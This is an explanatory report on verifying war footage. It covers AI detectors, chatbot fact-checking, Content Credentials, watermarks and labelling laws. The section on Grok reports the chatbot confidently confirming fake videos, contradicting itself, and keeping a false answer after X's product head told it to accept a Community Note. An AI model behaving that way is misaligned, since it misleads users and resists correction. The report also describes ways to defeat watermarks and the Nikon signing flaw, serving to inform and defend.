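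A detector that answers only "AI" or "not AI" cannot distinguish these cases from complete inventions:

| Picture | Did AI make or alter it? | Did the scene happen as described? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpened photo of the pilot | Yes | Yes, although AI invented some details |
| Altered photo of the Erbil fire | Yes | There was a fire, but a much smaller one |
| 2015 Tianjin explosion captioned as the Iran war | No | No |
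| Kouchari's photos of Niloofar Square | No good evidence of it | Yes |

News organisations should publish the blurry original in such cases. A sharper picture may attract more readers, but it gives anyone who wants to deny the event a real watermark to point to. In January, an AI-enhanced frame from a video of federal agents shooting Alex Pretti in Minneapolis caused a more serious error when some viewers mistook the phone in his hand for a weapon.

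### The words on the blanket

In May 2025, Bluesky users accused Saeed Ismail of being an AI creation after finding two strange words on his blanket, "pealistic" and "spfcation". An account called Rev. Howard Arson, with more than 20,000 followers, suggested that the words came from a prompt asking an image generator for a realistic blanket. Ismail, then 22, said his mother had bought the blanket at a market in northern Gaza before the war.

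Ismail posted more photos and a video of the blanket, but the accusations continued. Gizmodo's *The Rise of AI Is Making Life Even Harder for Real People* describes how its reporter confirmed his identity, which few people asking strangers for food money can get a journalist to do. Ismail showed his Palestinian identity card and, on a video call, walked around his room and showed the view from the window. The fundraising site GoFundMe also verified his campaign.

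Arson deleted the claim but stayed sceptical. He said such mistakes happen because people who see a feed that is half synthetic assume that the same proportion applies everywhere. To see the effect of that assumption, suppose that garbled lettering is six times as common in AI images of blankets as in real photographs of them. If half of all such appeals are fake, the odds that one with garbled lettering is fake are 6 to 1, or 86%. If only one appeal in 20 is fake, the odds are 6 to 19, or 24%, so the lettering is a reason to check, but the person appealing is still probably real.

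Arson had also suspected that a photograph of Sahar AlAjrami, a woman in Gaza whose sandals read "HAPPY LUCKY rlorE DNUI", was fake. Arson then found the same sandals in a Libyan shop's Facebook listing from June 2022, a much better check than studying the letters more closely. While people debated her shoes, they paid less attention to the plaster cast on her ten-year-old son's leg. She said an Israeli drone had shot him in the foot.

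### Asking Grok

X made Grok free to all users in March 2025, and three months later many of them relied on it to check footage of the war between Israel and Iran. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) collected about 450,000 of Grok's posts in English, Arabic and Spanish from 12 to 15 June. An AI classifier identified nearly 130,000 of them as about the conflict, and almost half of those dealt with misinformation and verification.

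The researchers examined Grok's answers about one AI-generated video of a destroyed airport, which had 6.8 million views. Users tagged the chatbot 353 times under the post, and it replied 312 times. Before a Community Note appeared, 31% of its replies said the video showed real damage at Tel Aviv's airport. The figure rises to 34% if it includes replies that accepted the damage as real but placed it at another airport. Grok sometimes contradicted itself within a minute. It also said the video contained the text "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", when the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

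An error rate of 31% is especially harmful when users can ask again. If each reply were an independent draw, someone who asked three times would have this chance of getting at least one false confirmation:

1 − 0.69³ ≈ 67%.

A user can then post a screenshot of that reply and leave out the other two.

Grok has misidentified authentic war images as older pictures from other places. In March 2026 a video showed fire running along drainage canals beside a Tehran boulevard after Israeli strikes. Grok identified it as a 2017 wildfire in Los Angeles and claimed the Persian signs had been edited in, according to RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*. It repeated the answer even after Nikita Bier, X's head of product, told it to accept a Community Note. In August 2025 it had identified an AFP photograph of Mariam Dawwas, a malnourished nine-year-old in Gaza,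 as a picture of a Yemeni child from 2018. People then accused a French lawmaker of spreading disinformation for sharing the photograph.

A chatbot's answer can also depend on how the question is asked. Factnameh's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it for Iran War* describes an AI-generated video of falling missiles that Grok called real when asked in English and linked to Gaza when asked in Arabic. Alex Mahadevan, who directs the media literacy project MediaWise, recommends narrow requests, such as asking a chatbot to read visible text or list landmarks, since a broad question like "Is this real?" can lead it to guess.

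### Newer tests

Later tests have found many more mistakes, although most provide little evidence of how often chatbots reject authentic footage. In *AI Fools Itself*, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) removed the watermarks from 20 Sora videos and asked chatbots two questions about each. Grok failed to identify the videos as AI-generated in 95% of the 40 attempts, ChatGPT in 92.5% and Gemini in 78%. A refusal to answer counted as a failure, though it may be the most honest response. OpenAI says ChatGPT cannot determine whether content is AI-generated. Every video in the test was fake, so a chatbot that called everything fake would have scored perfectly.

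In February 2026 Full Fact began asking several chatbots about claims just before publishing its own checks of them. It recorded 39 major errors in five months but does not say how many answers it collected. In one error, Gemini 3.1 Pro misidentified real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated, and it still did so after Full Fact published the correct answer.

Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel. It said the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims in its own retest. But Full Fact contacted Google after the trial, when Full Fact's articles were already online and a chatbot could find them. The retest therefore cannot show what Gemini would have answered when the claims were new.

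Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EviScene*, measured both kinds of error. Their test set had 377 images of situations that evidence supported and 1,150 that evidence refuted. Some of the supported images were AI-generated pictures of documented events, so a model had to judge the event and not just the file. These results are for models that could look at the image but not search the web:

| Model | Supported images accepted | Refuted images rejected |
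|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.6% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.7% | 96.5% |
| GLM-4.6V | 95.5% | 24.4% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly rejected more than two-thirds of the supported images, though it would score very well in a test that contained only fakes. GLM-4.6V accepted almost everything. Two people who consult different chatbots may therefore get opposite verdicts on the same image. GPT-5.5 gave sufficient evidence for its verdict in only 3.7% of cases. Search and other tools raised this to 50.5% but improved its verdicts only slightly.

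Search helps chatbots most when someone has already checked the claim. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots did surprisingly well on 30 questions about false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. These were written claims, and some had circulated for months. In the DFRLab study, Grok's answers about the airport also improved once it could cite a Community Note, which it did 67 times.

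During the 2026 war, Grok often relied on the fact-checking group Factnameh. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that Grok had mentioned the group 560 times in 17 languages by 8 April. Chatbots can thus spread a fact-checker's work to people who would never visit its website, but someone still has to pay for the hours of checking. A chatbot that answers before the checking is done can use little except the picture and other users' guesses.

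Grok is still attractive because it is fast. *Fact-check? True!* (2026), a study of 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about, found that it typically answered in 59 seconds, while 84.4% of the posts never received a Community Note. Volunteers wrote 2,981 notes confirming that posts were accurate, but X displayed none of them because its scoring system excludes such notes. Someone who knew about Vakili's pictures could have written a note defending Kouchari, but X could only have shown it as a correction under the accuser's post, not under a post of Kouchari's photographs.

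## How well AI detectors work on material from war zones

In October 2023, days after Hamas attacked Israel, the Israeli government's X account and Benjamin Netanyahu's office posted a photograph of a burned body, which they said was a baby killed in the attack. After the American commentator Ben Shapiro shared it, Jackson Hinkle, an influencer hostile to Israel, posted a screenshot showing that a free detector called AI or Not had labelled the picture AI-generated. One post with the screenshot drew more than 21 million views before it came down, according to the AI Incident Database.

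404 Media's *AI Images Detectors Are Being Used to Discredit the Real Horrors* reports that AI or Not gave its reporter the same answer about the photograph, while four other detectors found no AI. Hany Farid's software also rated it real. He noticed that a table leg and its screw were perfectly formed, which image generators rarely managed at the time, and that all the shadows were consistent with one overhead light. He concluded that the picture was "not even partially AI generated", but he could not say what it showed or when it was taken.

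ADL, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, reports that AI or Not gave the opposite verdict on another copy of the same photograph. The company later called its result "inconclusive", because compression and edits to hide identifying details had changed the file.

By then people were citing the result as proof that Israel's official accounts were spreading AI fabrications. They had some reason to be suspicious, since Israel had also said that Hamas beheaded 40 babies, a claim that the White House had withdrawn. But even a perfect detector could not settle whether the beheadings happened, because an authentic photograph of a burned body is not evidence of a beheading. Detectors also cast doubt on evidence from Gaza. 404 Media found that one tool rated an authentic photograph of a Palestinian journalist killed by Israeli bombing as 52% likely to be artificial.

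### What a score means

To train a detector, developers collect many real and AI-generated files and label each one. A neural network gives each file a score from 0 (real) to 1 (AI). Training software compares the score with the label and adjusts the network slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds the network usually separates the two groups well, but the developers don't choose which differences it relies on. Some are traces of generation, such as faint noise in a smooth sky, and others come from how the developers happened to collect the files.

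Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, found evidence that a detector called Skyra used a clip's length as a clue to whether it was fake. Skyra receives a video's frames along with the time of each frame. One version caught 33.8% of fakes when their lengths varied and 96.4% when the same generator made them all about five seconds long. When the researchers replaced the times with frame numbers and left the pictures unchanged, the advantage for five-second clips almost disappeared. Skyra probably learned this clue from its training data, where ending at exactly five seconds was correlated with whether a clip was labeled real or fake.

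When a website reports "73% AI", it is showing the network's output score. This score equals the chance that the file is fake only if the file resembles the training data and fakes are as common among the files being checked as they were in that data. Alimardani and Gregory add that users can't judge the score unless they know whether the tool suits the forger's technique.

A detector gives each file a score and labels it fake if the score passes a threshold, often 50%. A higher threshold flags fewer real files as fake but misses more fakes. Because these error rates depend on the threshold, researchers also report AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real file. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

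### Why scores fall on war footage

War footage often reaches an analyst after many people have forwarded it, and platforms compress a file each time somebody uploads it. Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Perception Gap*, simulated this repeated compression with settings they had measured on WhatsApp, TikTok, X and three other platforms. A detector called WaveRep had an AUC of 0.93 on the original videos and close to 0.5, no better than chance, after five rounds. WaveRep looks for fine noise left by generators. Compression removes that noise and adds its own patterns to both real and fake clips. Another detector, D3, measures changes between frames. Compression hardly affected it, but its AUC was only about 0.69 throughout.

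A recording of a screen, such as the Borhan Street video, is hard for detectors to assess for similar reasons. The second camera adds its own blur and noise to whatever traces remained in the first recording.

Ordinary camera faults also cause false positives. The detector D3 wrongly flagged real videos 39 percentage points more often when they had faults such as autofocus that kept readjusting, grain from low light or moving objects that looked skewed. Someone filming a night strike on a phone could easily produce several of these faults at once.

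Detectors that rely on a vision-language model, which analyses both pictures and text, have the opposite weakness. Liu and colleagues found that these detectors missed more fakes in clips of war, crime, disasters or security-camera footage. One of them, Ivy-xDetector, caught these fakes at roughly a third of its rate on other fakes, a drop of about 14 points. The researchers attribute this partly to the clips' poor quality and chaotic motion, which authentic footage of these events shares.

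Detectors also do poorly on video from new generators, even without compression. Liang and colleagues collected 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other crises, and used nine recent generators to continue each clip from its first frame. Seven older detectors, which do not use language models, had AUCs of 0.68 to 0.99 on earlier public tests. On the new clips, their average AUC was between 0.44 and 0.57, depending on the generator.

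Starting from a real picture, as somebody probably did with the gate of Evin prison, also helps a forger evade some detectors. Liang and colleagues tested five configurations of language-model detectors trained to detect generated video. On average, these caught 70.5% of the clips that one generator made from text alone, 42.7% when it also had a real first frame, and 28.3% when it had real first and last frames.

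Partial edits are hard to detect because most of the file is authentic, and a small synthetic area hardly changes a score for the whole image. In *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026), the hardest fakes to detect were real photographs edited with a phone's AI tools. A satellite picture with one fake crater should be difficult for the same reason.

Audio detectors struggle with other unfamiliar sounds and languages, as they did with the walkie-talkie recording from Sudan. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave three audio detectors extra training on recordings that had circulated online. The detectors were still about 7% less accurate on languages other than English and 18% less accurate when music played in the background, which a forger can add in seconds.

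### Tests on files that people really shared

Deepfake-Eval-2024 was an early sign that detectors that do well in the laboratory do poorly on fakes in circulation. The dataset contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that social media users, journalists and others flagged as suspicious in 2024. The average AUC of free, open-source detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on older test sets. The scores in the paper's main table give a drop of about 41% for video, so the 50% figure may include other models. With either figure, detectors that had scored almost perfectly on older test sets were close to guessing on this one.

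The best commercial tools, tested in late 2024, correctly classified 78% of videos, 89% of audio recordings and 82% of images. The audio figure is probably too high, because the researchers used commercial detectors to help label recordings they could not label any other way. They also removed images and videos without realistic faces, which would exclude many pictures of explosions and ruined buildings.

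*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, September 2025) tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from political incidents, most of them American. The best commercial tools reached 93.5% accuracy on images but only 77% on videos. Because most of the items were fake, a program that called everything fake would have scored 86% on the images and 82% on the videos, which is better than any of the three commercial video tools did.

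The published percentages also show how AI or Not did two years after its error over the burned body:

| AI or Not, September 2025 | Fakes missed | Real items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 24 of 200 | 1 of 32 |
| Videos | 24 of 141 | 19 of 32 |

It was now fairly dependable on images, but it labeled more than half of the real videos as fake. Hive, another commercial tool, labeled only three of the real videos as fake but missed 93 of the 141 fakes. The paper's text mistakenly swaps Hive's two kinds of error.

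Deshmukh and colleagues tested 36 detectors on 100 deliberately difficult images in 2026. The five commercial tools ranged from 41% to 96% accuracy. The most accurate, Neural Defend, gave no verdict on one fake. By the published rates, it caught 77 of the other 78 but also flagged three of the 21 real images as fake. The three least accurate commercial tools flagged no real images. The sample is too small to establish that these three are safer for an editor who mainly wants to avoid accusing an honest photographer, since a tool that wrongly flags one real image in ten would still get all 21 right about 11% of the time.

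The hardest recent test for video, published by Liu and colleagues in November 2026, includes wartime footage among its 10,000 clips. They set each of 18 detectors to flag no more than 1% of real videos, a sensible limit when a false positive could discredit evidence of a killing. At that setting, no detector caught more than 15% of the fakes. Liang and colleagues also simulated sharing on social media, which reduced the average share of fakes caught by their five configurations from 46% to 1.4%.

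The best commercial tools are often right about still images, but research detectors largely fail on war videos that people have shared repeatedly. Commercial video tools may do better than the 18 detectors from published research that Liu and colleagues tested. Their test also simulated at least five rounds of compression for 60% of the clips. A detector has a much better chance when an analyst gets the original file from the person who filmed it.

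### How well people do

Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, asked 165 people to sort difficult portraits into real and AI-generated. They were right 54% of the time, and practice helped little. In Liu and colleagues' study, 225 people judged 22 videos and were right about 55% of the time. They mistook about a third of the real clips for AI-generated ones, and the 13 AI specialists among them did no better than the students.

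Liang and colleagues' reviewers did somewhat better with footage of crises. They correctly identified generated clips 60.3% of the time, but they also labelled real clips as generated 22.8% of the time. Their accuracy depended heavily on the generator. They recognised only 40.7% of clips from Seedance 2.0, and 633 clips from various generators fooled all five people who judged them.

None of these people could search for an older copy, find the street on a map or call a witness. The results are therefore a good guide to how well someone scrolling through a feed can judge a clip, but a fact-checker with an afternoon to investigate may do better. People may also judge more accurately when they work together, although *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) found that a Reddit community became less accurate as generators improved.

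### When half the alarms are wrong

Even a detector that makes few mistakes can raise many false alarms if most of the files it checks are real. Assume that 100 of 1,000 clips are fake, and that a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of real clips:

Fakes flagged: 0.9 × 100 = 90

Real clips flagged: 0.1 × 900 = 90

If a detector catches 90% of fakes but also flags 10% of real clips, then in a batch of 1,000 clips with 100 fakes, it flags 90 fakes and 90 real clips, so half of its alarms are wrong. If 500 of the clips are fake, it flags 450 fakes and 50 real clips, so only a tenth of its alarms are wrong. The share of wrong alarms therefore depends on how many of the clips are fake, even when the detector's error rates stay the same.

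A "not AI" result, by contrast, is less reliable in the second group. About 1% of the clips that pass in the first group are fake (10 of 820), compared with 10% in the second (50 of 500).

The table below applies the same sum to measured error rates, still assuming that 100 of the 1,000 clips are fake.

| Who or what judges the clips | Fakes flagged | Real clips flagged | Share of alarms that are wrong |
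|---|---|---|---|
| The assumed detector | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| WaveRep, at a 1% false positive rate | 14 | 9 | 39% |
| Liang and colleagues' reviewers | 60 | 205 | 77% |

WaveRep raises few false alarms but misses 86 of the 100 fakes. The reviewers catch many more, but more than three-quarters of the items they call fake would be real. That may help explain why so many people call real war footage fake without meaning to deceive.

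Nobody knows the true share of fakes in a war, and any estimate depends on which clips people choose to check. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) provide a rough guide from about 86,000 videos on X that volunteers had described as misleading in Community Notes. They classified 12.8% as AI-generated and 75.6% as authentic footage with a false caption. A perfect AI detector would label the miscaptioned videos as real, and a careless reader might take that as confirmation of the caption.

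### Experts for disputed cases

WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force gives journalists an alternative to relying on a single detection score. A newsroom or fact-checking group sends WITNESS a disputed file, as BOOM did with Netanyahu's café video, and WITNESS passes it to specialists. Alimardani and Gregory describe methods that analysts can combine. Some tools check for mismatches between sound and picture, some compare a public figure's face or voice with verified recordings, and others search for statistical traces of AI. The specialists also look for physically impossible details.

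Using several methods helps because each tends to fail on different files. If compression has erased the noise that one tool needs, an old photograph of the same place may still expose the fake. People can also explain a false positive, as they did when tools flagged the sharp edge between Netanyahu's cup and his jacket. But the Borhan Street video shows that experts can combine these methods and still disagree with equally qualified experts elsewhere.

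Alimardani and Gregory do not say how long the Force usually takes or what share of its cases it leaves unresolved. An editor would need both figures to decide whether to hold a story while waiting for an answer.

WITNESS has also published TRIED, a framework of steps to make detection tools available and useful to people on the front lines. According to Alimardani and Gregory, people in a conflict often can't get the tools at all. When they can, the tools may not be designed for the local language or the kind of file they have, or the results may make no sense to a journalist or a sceptical public.

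The benchmarks mostly measure something narrower than performance on material from war zones. A reporter in Khartoum can't tell from Neural Defend's 96% score whether the tool works on a Sudanese Arabic voice note forwarded ten times. The reporter needs the tool's error rates on that kind of file, or a clear warning that the developers haven't tested it.

### Wider access and confident errors

Detectors can be useful when a trained person treats the result as one clue. Several helped show that the Pakistani general's voice was synthetic, but fact-checkers also had the real press conference as evidence. Without good tools, local journalists have to send a clip abroad and wait while it spreads among people they could have warned.

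AI or Not was free and easy to use in October 2023, which is how one wrong answer became a screenshot with millions of views. Each additional tool also gives an accuser another chance to get a result that labels a real picture fake. If five detectors each wrongly flag 10% of real pictures, and their errors are independent, 41% of real pictures will be flagged by at least one detector. Farid told 404 Media that with dozens of tools giving contradictory answers, "there's not a lot of signal there". He called the misuse of their results "a second level of disinformation".

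Restricting access would do little about this, because anyone who wants a screenshot can already use free detectors and chatbots. It would mostly keep people from using the better tools. Lin and colleagues found that paid detectors generally outperformed free ones, so a small newsroom in a war zone may have to rely on the tools most likely to give it wrong results. Giving these newsrooms paid detectors, along with training and someone to call about a strange result, would probably do more good than harm.

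A public website that gives a one-word verdict is harder to defend. Its operator could at least block files that are too small or too compressed, and show the false positive rate for similar files beside each result. The company behind AI or Not decided that the result for the image of the burned body should have been "inconclusive" only after a screenshot of the original verdict had spread. That result might have disappointed the person who ran the test, but a screenshot of it would have been much less persuasive.

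## Content Credentials, watermarks and the laws that require labels

Detectors search a file for traces that an AI tool left by accident, but cameras and AI tools can also mark files deliberately. Content Credentials are signed records of a file's origin and edits, and they can help a photographer show that a picture is real. Watermarks are signals hidden in generated media, and they can help an analyst show that an image or recording is fake. Several governments now require such marks. In the European Union, the grace period for older AI generators ended on 2 December 2026.

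### From the camera to the reader

A photojournalist can photograph a bombed apartment block with a camera that supports Content Credentials, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). C2PA is a group of technology and media companies.

The camera first runs the picture through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a single number of fixed length. With the common function SHA-256, changing one pixel gives a completely different number. The chance that another picture would happen to have the same number is:

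1 ÷ 2²⁵⁶ ≈ 1 in 10⁷⁷.

The camera then writes a manifest, the technical name for a credential. In an example from C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, the manifest holds information about the camera, a small copy of the picture and the hashes. The camera signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number stored in the device, and embeds the signed manifest in the file. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which can't be used to make a new signature. A certificate shows which company the key belongs to.

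At the news agency, an editor crops and brightens the picture. This changes the pixels, so the camera's hash no longer matches. If the editing program supports the standard, it checks the camera's manifest before the edit and records the result. After the edit, it writes a second manifest that lists the changes, includes the camera's manifest and contains a hash of the new version. The program signs this second manifest with its own key. When a newspaper resizes the picture for its website, the publishing software adds a third manifest in the same way.

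A reader's software calculates the hash of the downloaded file and compares it with the one in the newest manifest. It also checks whether the signature is valid, whether the certificate traces back to an issuer on a trusted list, and whether the certificate has been revoked. If every check passes, the reader can see the file's recorded history.

The reader's software cannot repeat the check on the original photograph, because the website's file no longer contains all of the original's pixels. The reader has to trust the editing program's record that the original was valid. That record can also miss edits. According to C2PA, if someone crops a picture in a program that doesn't support the standard and then opens it in one that does, whoever signs next implicitly vouches for the crop. The same would apply to an unrecorded edit that removed a body from the rubble.

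### What the signatures prove

A valid credential proves that nobody has changed the file since the last signature and that the signer had access to a trusted key. It does not prove that the scene was genuine. If a militia asks neighbours to lie down in the rubble and play dead, a signed photograph of them will pass every check. A signed photograph of a screen displaying an AI image may pass too. Sony's system records depth information to detect when the camera has photographed a flat screen instead of a real scene.

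A false caption also leaves the credential intact, because the words in a social media post are not part of the signed file. Someone could post a signed picture of a 2023 military exercise as a raid from this morning, but the signed date would contradict the caption. Exposing false captions this way could be more useful than identifying AI, because most of the misleading videos in the study of Community Notes by Chrysidis and colleagues were authentic footage with false captions. It works only if the platform keeps the credential and shows readers the date.

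The signature is also only as reliable as the device that makes it. Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6III camera in August 2025. Within weeks, the photographer Adam Horshack found that the camera's multiple-exposure mode could combine a new shot with an unsigned picture from the memory card and sign the result. He used the flaw to get a valid signature on an AI image of a pug flying an aeroplane. Nikon suspended the service and withdrew all the certificates it had issued.

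The camera had put a valid signature on a picture it had not taken, without anyone breaking the cryptography. Withdrawing the certificates was the right response, but it also invalidated the credentials of photographers who had done nothing wrong. Horshack published his discovery, but an intelligence agency that found a similar flaw would have good reason to keep it secret and use it during a war.

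### How a watermark works

SynthID, Google's watermark, is part of the picture or sound itself, so it can survive when a platform removes the attached data. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, trained two neural networks together, one to make small changes to an image and the other to detect them.

A much simpler watermark shows why such a signal survives some damage but not all. Suppose that software brightens half the pixels in a picture by one unit and darkens the other half by one unit, following a secret random pattern. To look for the mark, it adds up the pixels that should be brighter and subtracts the rest. In a picture without the mark, the result will be close to zero, apart from chance variation. If the brightness of ordinary pixels varies by about 20 units, a marked picture of a million pixels scores this many standard deviations above zero:

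1 × √1,000,000 ÷ 20 = 50.

Now suppose somebody crops the picture to a tenth of its area and a messaging app's compression erases nine-tenths of each change:

0.1 × √100,000 ÷ 20 ≈ 1.6.

About one unmarked picture in 18 would, by chance, score as high as the watermarked picture does after cropping and compression, so the software can no longer distinguish it from unmarked ones. Cropping alone would have left a score of 16 and compression alone a score of 5, both far too high to be chance. SynthID uses a more sophisticated pattern, but war footage is often both cropped and compressed.

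Tests of real watermarks have found similar weaknesses. When broadcasters at the EBU (2026) gave SynthID's checker a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image, the checker missed it. They also cite a July 2026 Reuters test in which Meta's checker failed to identify some of the company's own AI images after cropping. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping can destroy the signal.

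Watermarks also cover only the tools of companies that take part. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, Google's public detector can recognise media from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow. Meta has its own watermark, called Content Seal, and TikTok's owner ByteDance has a separate checker for its own tools. An analyst with a clip of unknown origin may have to try them all. Even if none finds anything, the clip may still be AI-generated, because someone could have run an open model on their own computer with the watermark switched off.

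OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes a checker that, sensibly, draws no conclusion about whether OpenAI's tools made a file if it finds no mark. The checker supports images, audio and PDFs, but not video. An analyst who suspected that a video of a weeping soldier came from Sora would have to upload a still frame, which might not retain a signal.

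A picture of a real event can also contain a watermark, as the sharpened photograph of the American pilot in Kuwait did. A propagandist could add one deliberately by using Google's editor to make a trivial change to an authentic photograph of a massacre, then circulate the marked copy as proof that the massacre never happened. Google's checker looks for media "created or altered" with AI, and people who share the result may not mention that the picture could be real but altered.

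### Adoption by late 2026

AI companies have marked far more files than anyone has checked. By May 2026, Google had put SynthID on more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio, up from about 10 billion items a year earlier, PPC Land reports. People had used the check in the Gemini app 50 million times:

100 billion ÷ 50 million = 2,000 marked images and videos for every check.

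Most of those files were probably harmless, and platforms can read watermarks automatically. But few readers will upload a picture to check it before they share it.

OpenAI has attached Content Credentials to images since 2024. It added SynthID watermarks to images in May 2026 and to audio at the end of July. It uses both because credentials can hold much more information, while watermarks are harder to lose.

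Efforts to sign authentic pictures have progressed more slowly. Leica sold the first camera with Content Credentials in 2023, and Sony, Canon and Nikon have since added them to some professional models. Also in 2023, Reuters worked with Canon and the research group Starling Lab to test a system that signs photographs as they are taken, using pictures that a photojournalist took in Ukraine. Phones matter more than professional cameras for war footage, because witnesses film most of it. Google's Pixel 10 adds credentials to its photographs, and the company planned to add them to video on the Pixel 8, 9 and 10, according to a daily.dev summary of its May 2026 announcement. Those phones are expensive, and most people in Khartoum or Gaza have other models.

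A signature made in the camera is of little use to readers if a platform deletes it. OpenAI notes that metadata can disappear when people upload, resize, convert or screenshot a file. C2PA's remedy is a "durable" credential, which uses a watermark or a fingerprint calculated from the picture's appearance. Software can use either one to find a copy of the manifest in online storage after someone has removed it from the file, but the platform has to look for it.

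Two tests in the autumn of 2025 suggested that platforms seldom labelled AI-generated content. The Washington Post made a video with Sora, left its Content Credentials in place and uploaded it to eight platforms. Only YouTube gave users any sign that the video was artificial, in a notice in its description. Indicator, the publication run by Silverman and Mantzarlis, tested 516 posts of AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled about 30% of them.

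The Post's test used a single video, so it can't give a rate for any platform. Both tests also predate the EU's rules and OpenAI's use of SynthID, and platforms may have improved since then. But neither test involved much effort to evade the labels. Someone posting a fake missile strike can remove the metadata first, which should make labeling it harder for platforms.

Meta began announcing plans to label AI content in February 2024, according to Reinisch (2026) in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*. It now also plans to label Instagram pictures whose credentials show that they came from a camera. Such labels could help a photographer accused of using AI, as Erfan Kouchari was after the strike on Niloofar Square. They would have to let viewers see the unedited version, since Kouchari had heavily processed the pictures he published.

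### Risks for witnesses

A detailed credential may most endanger the people whose evidence most needs protection. If a protest video from Iran has already spread and the police want to know who filmed it, an exact time, location and device number could lead them to the balcony where it was filmed. The credential matters less at a checkpoint, where a guard who finds the video on a phone can make an arrest without it.

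C2PA's main reply is that the standard does not require anyone's name. The signature normally belongs to the company that made the camera or software. Photographers and agencies can add a name through a separate extension, described in Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* (2024). Leaving names out protects witnesses only partly, because if a camera signs every picture with the same certificate, police who seize the camera can connect it to every picture its owner has published from it. Google tried to prevent this on the Pixel 10 by using a new key and certificate for each photograph, so that nobody could link two pictures by their signatures.

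Witnesses can also send footage to a human rights group they trust, and the group removes the identifying details and signs the new version. The public then has to trust the group instead of the phone's record. That is reasonable when the group is well known, but it won't persuade people who already think the group is biased. Storing manifests online is another risk, because a record may remain after a frightened witness deletes the video from the phone.

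Alimardani and Rigot recommend apps that give witnesses control over these choices, such as ProofMode and Tella. ProofMode, developed by the Guardian Project and WITNESS, runs on an ordinary phone. When the user takes a picture, the app calculates its hash, collects data such as the time, location and nearby mobile phone masts, and signs the record with a key created on the phone. The user can turn off the location and other sensitive details, and can share the picture without the record. Tella encrypts footage and keeps it out of the phone's gallery, and users can disguise the app's icon as a calculator. This hides the footage from a guard who scrolls through the gallery, but one who recognises the app can still force the phone's owner to open it.

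Hashes also let a witness prove that a file existed by a certain date without revealing what it shows. Suppose someone with the Tajrish strike video had published its hash, a string of 64 letters and digits, on the day of the attack. The hash wouldn't have identified the person who had the video. When the footage came out 18 days later, anyone with the same file could have recalculated the hash. A match would have shown that no forger had made the video afterwards from pictures of the wreckage.

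A hash published on the day would not rule out a fake made within the hour, such as the Evin clip. Publishing one also requires brief internet access. For blackouts, Alimardani and Rigot suggest Briar and Delta Chat, messaging apps that can help people stay in contact when a state cuts the network. Someone still has to get the hash to a place where others can confirm the date.

Wider use of credentials may also lead people to distrust every picture without one. C2PA says it does not want a two-tier system, but its answer to the question of whether people should distrust unsigned media is "Maybe." The right answer depends on how common credentials are. Suppose that fakes never have valid ones and that 10% of authentic pictures from a city do. When a picture has none, the odds that it is authentic change by a factor of:

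0.90 ÷ 1 = 0.9.

That is hardly any evidence against it. If 95% of authentic pictures had credentials, the factor would be 0.05, and a missing credential would be a serious reason for doubt. So the more widely the standard is adopted, the more reasonable it will be to suspect unsigned pictures, many of which will come from people with old phones or people who removed the data to stay safe.

Editors can reduce this harm by considering how common credentials are in the place where the picture was taken. A missing credential might be odd for an agency photographer with a new Sony camera, but it means nothing for a teenager in El Fasher with a second-hand phone. Platforms could also avoid marking unsigned pictures with anything that looks like a warning.

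### Whom the laws bind

The EU, China, India and California have all passed rules on labelling AI media, but they place the duties on different people.

| Rules | AI companies | Platforms | Person who posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Must add machine-readable marks, from 2 August 2026 for new systems and 2 December for older ones | No duty under this article | Must visibly label deepfakes made with AI for professional purposes, from 2 August 2026 |
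| China's labelling measures, from 1 September 2025 | Must add visible labels and hidden metadata | Must check for metadata and label posts | Must declare AI content |
| India's amended IT rules, from 20 February 2026 | Must add visible labels and, where feasible, permanent metadata | Large ones must ask users about AI, check their answers and add labels | Must declare AI content on large platforms |
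| California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025 | Large ones must add hidden marks and offer a free checker, from 2 August 2026 | Large ones must show provenance data and not knowingly remove it, from 1 January 2027 | No duty |

The EU's later date comes from the Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July 2026. The amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives companies until 2 December to comply if their generators were on the market before 2 August. Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, released in November, had to comply immediately. Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that companies that don't comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

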